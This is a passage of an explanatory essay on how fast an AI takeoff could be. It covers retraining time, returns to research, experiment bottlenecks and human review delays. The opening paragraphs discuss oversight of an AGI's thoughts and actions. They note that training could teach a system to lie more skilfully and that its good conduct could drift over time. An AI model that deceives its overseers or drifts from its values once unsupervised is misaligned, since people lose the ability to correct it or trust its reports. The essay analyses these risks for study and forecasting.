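Developers could train another part of the system to translate each thought into a short scorecard, with entries for honesty or following rules. People could read the scorecard, but Byrnes points out that people already know honesty is good, so a program could grade it just as well and much faster. People would do most of their work beforehand, deciding what the scorecard should include and testing whether it was accurate.

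Grading a system's actions is more practical than grading its thoughts, because a reward model can do most of the grading. Byrnes still expects this to go wrong. People can punish only the lies they notice, so the training may teach the system to lie more skilfully.

A system with continual learning would also keep changing after its childhood ended. Byrnes asks how anyone could be sure that an AGI sincerely trying to behave well today will still be doing so in six months. At a speed factor of 100, those six months would be fifty subjective years. People don't expect a good upbringing to guarantee someone's conduct for fifty years, so some supervision would probably have to continue as long as the AGI kept learning.

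### AI help for reviewers

Supporters of human review can reply that AI will speed up the reviewers too. If an assistant cut the ten-minute review to two minutes, the limit on the overall factor would rise from 48 to 240. At a speed factor of 100, the overall factor would rise from 32 to 71. At a speed factor of 1,000, the review would still take most of the time, but a developer would have much less reason to drop it.

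Whether this works depends on how much the assistant finds and how long a person needs to check its findings. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. Such an assistant would help a human reviewer by raising some points they would otherwise miss, but the reviewer would have to take time to identify the nearly one in five that were wrong.

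Replacing the people worked less well. Three AI reviewers commented on 83.0 per cent of the parts of a paper that the human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms. Human reviewers rarely agree with one another either, so this isn't simply a failure by the AI. Two people made the same criticism of the same part only 3.4 per cent of the time, against 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers. People evidently notice very different things, so a second human reviewer adds a lot. A second AI reviewer is more likely to repeat the first and may also miss the same faults.

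People who received AI reviews at a large AI conference had a similar impression. In a survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent found the reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not. However, 49.4 per cent thought the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions, and authors may like a review for reasons other than its accuracy.

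Both results concern reviews that AI wrote alone. They make it plausible that a person with an AI assistant would find more faults, but they don't show that the person would finish sooner. A reviewer who reads both the paper and an AI's comments may well take longer. The time saving would come from letting people skip whatever the AI had approved, and it would then matter a great deal which faults AI reviewers tend to miss.

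AI help may be least useful for judging an AGI's values from its thoughts. Byrnes doubts that an AGI could follow the thoughts of an equally capable one in real time, and thinks that even running a thousand times faster would probably not be enough. He also considers a tower of AGIs in which each supervises a slightly more capable one. No AGI would supervise the one at the bottom, so people would have to find another way to make it safe.

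## What training time and speed imply for takeoff

Even if the first AGI needed twenty years of training, its owner could then copy it like any other file. Each person needs their own twenty-year upbringing, but a million copies of the AGI would need no further training, only chips to run on. If the training cost $10 billion, it would add $10,000 to the cost of each copy, which is less than most people's schooling costs. A long training would therefore delay the first AGI but add little to the time between the first and the millionth.

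Many of the chips needed to run copies of an AGI would already be in place from training it. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. At equal efficiency, the 100,000 chips that could train Llama 3.1 405B in ten and a half days could then run almost 500,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic when running a model than when training one, but even at a tenth of the training efficiency, they could run about 50,000 copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

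Copying a system produces more instances of it but doesn't improve it. Takeoff also requires better systems, and if developers have to train each one from scratch, every generation adds its own training time.

### Retraining each new system

Tom Davidson considers this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He assumes that AI already does all AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed. He counts progress in doublings of software. For example, one doubling could mean that training a system of the same ability takes half as much computation.

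Davidson's main quantity is N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. If N is 5 and software doubles every month at first, after five doublings it will double about every two weeks. A smaller N means faster acceleration. He very roughly estimates N at 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

With retraining, AI researchers improve the software in each cycle and then train a new system with it. To double the pace of the cycle, they have to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth can halve the training time, if the developer uses it to train an equally capable system with half the computation instead of a more capable one with the same amount. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If one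 doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

Halving the computation halves the training time only if the chips stay equally busy in the shorter run. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimated limits, the 145-day run on 100,000 chips could shrink this way to about three days, which would take almost six doublings of software. After that, the links between chips would limit training speed. Training time would fall only with the square root of the computation, so each further halving would take two doublings. Davidson's five doublings would then become seven instead of six, and progress would still accelerate.

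His other method gives a much longer delay. He built a spreadsheet that begins with an AGI whose training took 100 days and with software doubling roughly once a month, about ten times the pace of early 2025. It calculates how long software takes to reach infinity:

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
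| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last row also assumes that software doubles every two weeks at the start, so N is only part of the reason its times are short. Davidson concludes that if training runs still take about three months when AI takes over the research, a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months.

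The two methods give different results because they start from different situations. In the simple calculation, developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time software doubles every month. In the spreadsheet, progress is suddenly ten times faster while a run still takes 100 days, which would fit a world where the automation of AI research came as a surprise.

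Developers would have a strong reason to shorten their training runs in advance. Sevilla and colleagues calculate the longest sensible run as one divided by the yearly growth rate. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, that is about 44 days. This lies between Davidson's two starting points, and at N = 3 it would put the explosion between 10 and 16 months. But runs were getting longer up to 2026, so developers would have to reverse that trend.

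The spreadsheet may also overestimate the delay caused by retraining. The version with retraining splits computation evenly between research and training, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research, so some of the delay comes from doing less research. On the other hand, in the spreadsheet new training adds to the old, as if developers kept improving one system. Training each system from scratch would take longer.

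Some improvements need no retraining. Davidson lists better instructions to the model, better tools, and storing the weights in fewer digits so that the model runs faster. Developers can also improve the scaffolding, the software that breaks a task into steps and passes them to the model. He thinks that fine-tuning, a short additional training of the existing weights, may count too. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training computation would, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times. If enough such improvements remained when AI took over the research, the first part of a takeoff could take less time than any training run.

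### What "infinity" means here

Software becomes infinitely good in Davidson's spreadsheet because each step of improvement takes less time than the last. An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff works the same way. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and do the work of making them faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Davidson notes that real AI would run into some other limit first.

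The philosopher Toby Ord retells Solomonoff's example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and works out what such a result requires. He focuses on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its improved successor. Many models leave this out because they treat progress as continuous. Ord shows that when generation time is included, capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The size of each improvement makes almost no difference. Even if every system were a thousand times better than the last, a fixed generation time of one month would allow only twelve improvements a year.

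Suppose the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into 1,000 days. But suppose no generation can take less than a week, because people have to approve each system or some tests can't go any faster. The developer reaches that minimum after about 26 generations, or two and a half years, and then completes 52 generations a year.

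The minimum is again W, the time tied to the outside world. It rules out infinite progress but still allows a very fast takeoff. If each of the 52 generations in a year were 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability would rise about 140-fold. Ord thinks a takeoff could plausibly begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over more of the work, hold a much faster, steady rate for a while, and then level off. He adds that progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating at all. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

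Some measures of AI can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a machine that never makes a mistake has an infinite average time between mistakes. According to Ord, METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly. A model with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it might still be unable to learn on the job.

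### Whether progress would accelerate

Retraining matters less if software progress wouldn't accelerate anyway. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Once AI does the research, a doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, because twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and more time if r is below 1.

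They began with a study of image recognition, in which the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. They then adjusted this figure five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
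| The computation available for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no bigger machines on which to look for new methods | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI does all the research | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are guesses, and an error of a factor of two in any of the last four would push the final figure below 1 or well above it. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate, which follows almost directly from the range they chose.

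In their model, the time for each doubling depends on the time for the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much additional researchers help, given that they get in one another's way and share a fixed amount of computation. Its median value is 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, and the pace would double after about 20 doublings. Acceleration is therefore much slower than with the N of 5 that Davidson had used five months earlier.

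They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, which they estimate are six to sixteen years of progress away at recent rates. If the limits are ten years of progress away, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings. By then the pace has risen only about 15 per cent above its starting level. So if the median values are right, acceleration adds very little, and most of the effect comes from the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research.

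To estimate that jump, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company gets 900 times as much thinking, but in their model software progress becomes only 15 times faster. Faster thinking multiplies the rate of progress by 5.5, and the extra researchers multiply it by 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Serial speed therefore speeds up progress about twice as much as the same factor in copies, as Yudkowsky argued, though both have steeply diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

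Even without much acceleration, an eightfold jump has large effects. In one model, the estimated probability that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year is about 60 per cent, and the probability for at least ten years of progress is about 20 per cent. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the probabilities are 40 and 10 per cent. A version of the model that includes retraining leads to the same broad conclusions.

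Faster thinking would account for only a small part of the change over such a year. Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt's guess that six years of progress would take a company from 30,000 AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast as people to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast as people. The number of researchers would grow a thousandfold, but their speed only fourfold.

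### Experiments as a bottleneck

Researchers doing 900 times more thinking would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. A fast researcher can check a proof or reread a paper at thinking speed, but a trial training run takes as long as the chips need. Davidson and Houlden assume that better thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, for instance by choosing more informative ones or running them at a smaller scale. They cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to make progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computation. The slowdown would be much larger if research needed thinking and experiments in fixed proportions. A tenth of the computation would then mean a tenth of the progress, and more thinking without more experiments would soon stop helping.

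*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to measure how far one can replace the other was inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If this is typical, waiting for experiments could easily delay a takeoff more than waiting for the final run. But experiments need less computation as training becomes more efficient, which is why Eth and Davidson think progress could keep accelerating despite both delays.

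### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Davidson and Houlden describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists ask how strongly improvements in AI already speed up research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more people, chips or other outside inputs.

In their calculation, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so research effort has had to double for every doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, by about 4.5 points. AI can therefore keep up the pace by itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research productivity, or about 15 per cent per point. They estimate from AI companies' reports about their engineers that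 each point has recently added about 9 per cent. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half, so the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

This result is uncertain. The estimate of 9 per cent depends on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which vary widely. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its models. The estimate for algorithms is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated 9. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share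 of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The economists find that the return per point has been rising, so it could cross the threshold soon. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The economists' finding is also compatible with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, because people still do much of the research that AI would do in the later scenario.

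AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose AI can improve a process that uses half of a training run's computation, but not the other half. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would only become twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's limit again, applied to software instead of processors. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial improvements to produce growth spurts that end when the unimproved part uses most of the computation. They think AI will help most where a computer can easily check an improvement, such as making a model run faster, and least with work such as designing new kinds of networks. Progress could also be fast in AI research itself and in other tasks that are easy to check, with little progress in most of the economy.

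A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still contribute to fast progress. Companies keep buying more chips, and better AI earns them money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop because they require building factories and power stations.

### How long takeoff might last

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Davidson and Houlden note that he was unsure which to expect but thought a transition within days or weeks was plausible. In his account, the speed depends on the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. A digital mind could supply a great deal of effort very quickly, and he thought the system might be easy to improve.

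A takeoff within days leaves no time to train a large new model from scratch. On the earlier estimates, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes at least about 20 days if it is to avoid much waste. So either the system would have to become superintelligent mainly through improvements that don't require retraining, or training would have to use far less computation than it does now. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor, could finish in about a day.

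Byrnes expects training to need far less. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a new, brain-like method will replace today's language models and that takeoff will then be very sharp. He guesses that once the method produces anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take zero to 30 person-years of research. Thirty people could do that in a year without any help from AI, so his takeoff doesn't depend on a feedback loop. This estimate starts later than his 2021 estimate of three to six years of engineering, which began with the first crude program. If Hanson is right that minds work because of thousands of small details, the simple algorithm Byrnes expects doesn't exist, and the remaining research would take something like millions of person-years.

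The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a takeoff from today's methods. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the group estimates that at full speed it would take about 1.5 years to get from an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That would be enough time to train five generations one after another if each took 100 days.

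The generations would probably get closer together toward the end. Gan's model of this period assumes that, for the same computation, AI research becomes ten times as fast by the end, and that computation doubles every six months. If research speed also rises with the square root of computation, an example Gan gives, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A single 100-day training run would take up nearly all of those three months. Such a takeoff therefore needs much shorter runs near the end, or improvements that don't require a new run.

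Forecasts of this kind have changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. A few months later, the group reported that its estimates had moved earlier again. *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the previous model, had a median of eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff faster than that. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

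In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not provided the strong evidence it needs. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process with many parts can't go faster than its slowest part allows, and that enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their hardware improved exponentially.

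The diminishing returns are real, and they are why r might be below 1. The chess example is weaker. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. It's not obvious which scale better describes a machine's ability to do AI research. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to assume an explosion, but showing that r will be below 1 would require measurements like those Cunningham and colleagues are trying to make.

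### Tests that can't go faster

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the need for physical experiments will limit even a superintelligence. Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, says a correct idea doesn't become knowledge until somebody has tested it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Archimedes, though brilliant, couldn't have worked out relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years.

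He tested the argument with a simulation in which agents look for useful discoveries among many worthless ideas. A more intelligent agent picks a good idea more often, but every test takes the same time whoever runs it. If b is the share of choices an agent makes with perfect judgement and q is the share of ideas that are good, then:

chance of testing a good idea = b + (1 − b) × q

An agent with b = 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as one with b = 0.1, however rare good ideas are. If all the ideas are good, the two are equally fast. An agent with perfect judgement finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

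The ninefold limit follows from how Luuk set up the simulation. His agents can't think of a quicker test, learn ten things from one experiment or run a thousand experiments at once, all of which a superintelligence would presumably try. The limit also depends on the assumed figure of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and at 0.01 it would be ninetyfold. The general point is sounder. Perfect judgement saves the time others waste on bad ideas, but the necessary tests still take time.

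Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where a computer can run the tests. Most AI research is digital, so his argument gives little reason to expect a slow software intelligence explosion. It applies better to what would come afterwards, since a system that became superintelligent in a year might still need many more years to develop new drugs, materials or factories.

People can also deliberately add delays to digital work. In some versions of the simulation, an agent needed permission for certain steps, and each permission took much longer than a test. This cut the advantage of the agent with b at 0.9 over the one with b at 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The more capable agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so it spent a larger share of its time waiting for permission, as in the example of the ten-minute review. A developer or government that wanted a slower takeoff could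 require tests and approval before each new generation starts work, but this would only work if its competitors had to wait as well.
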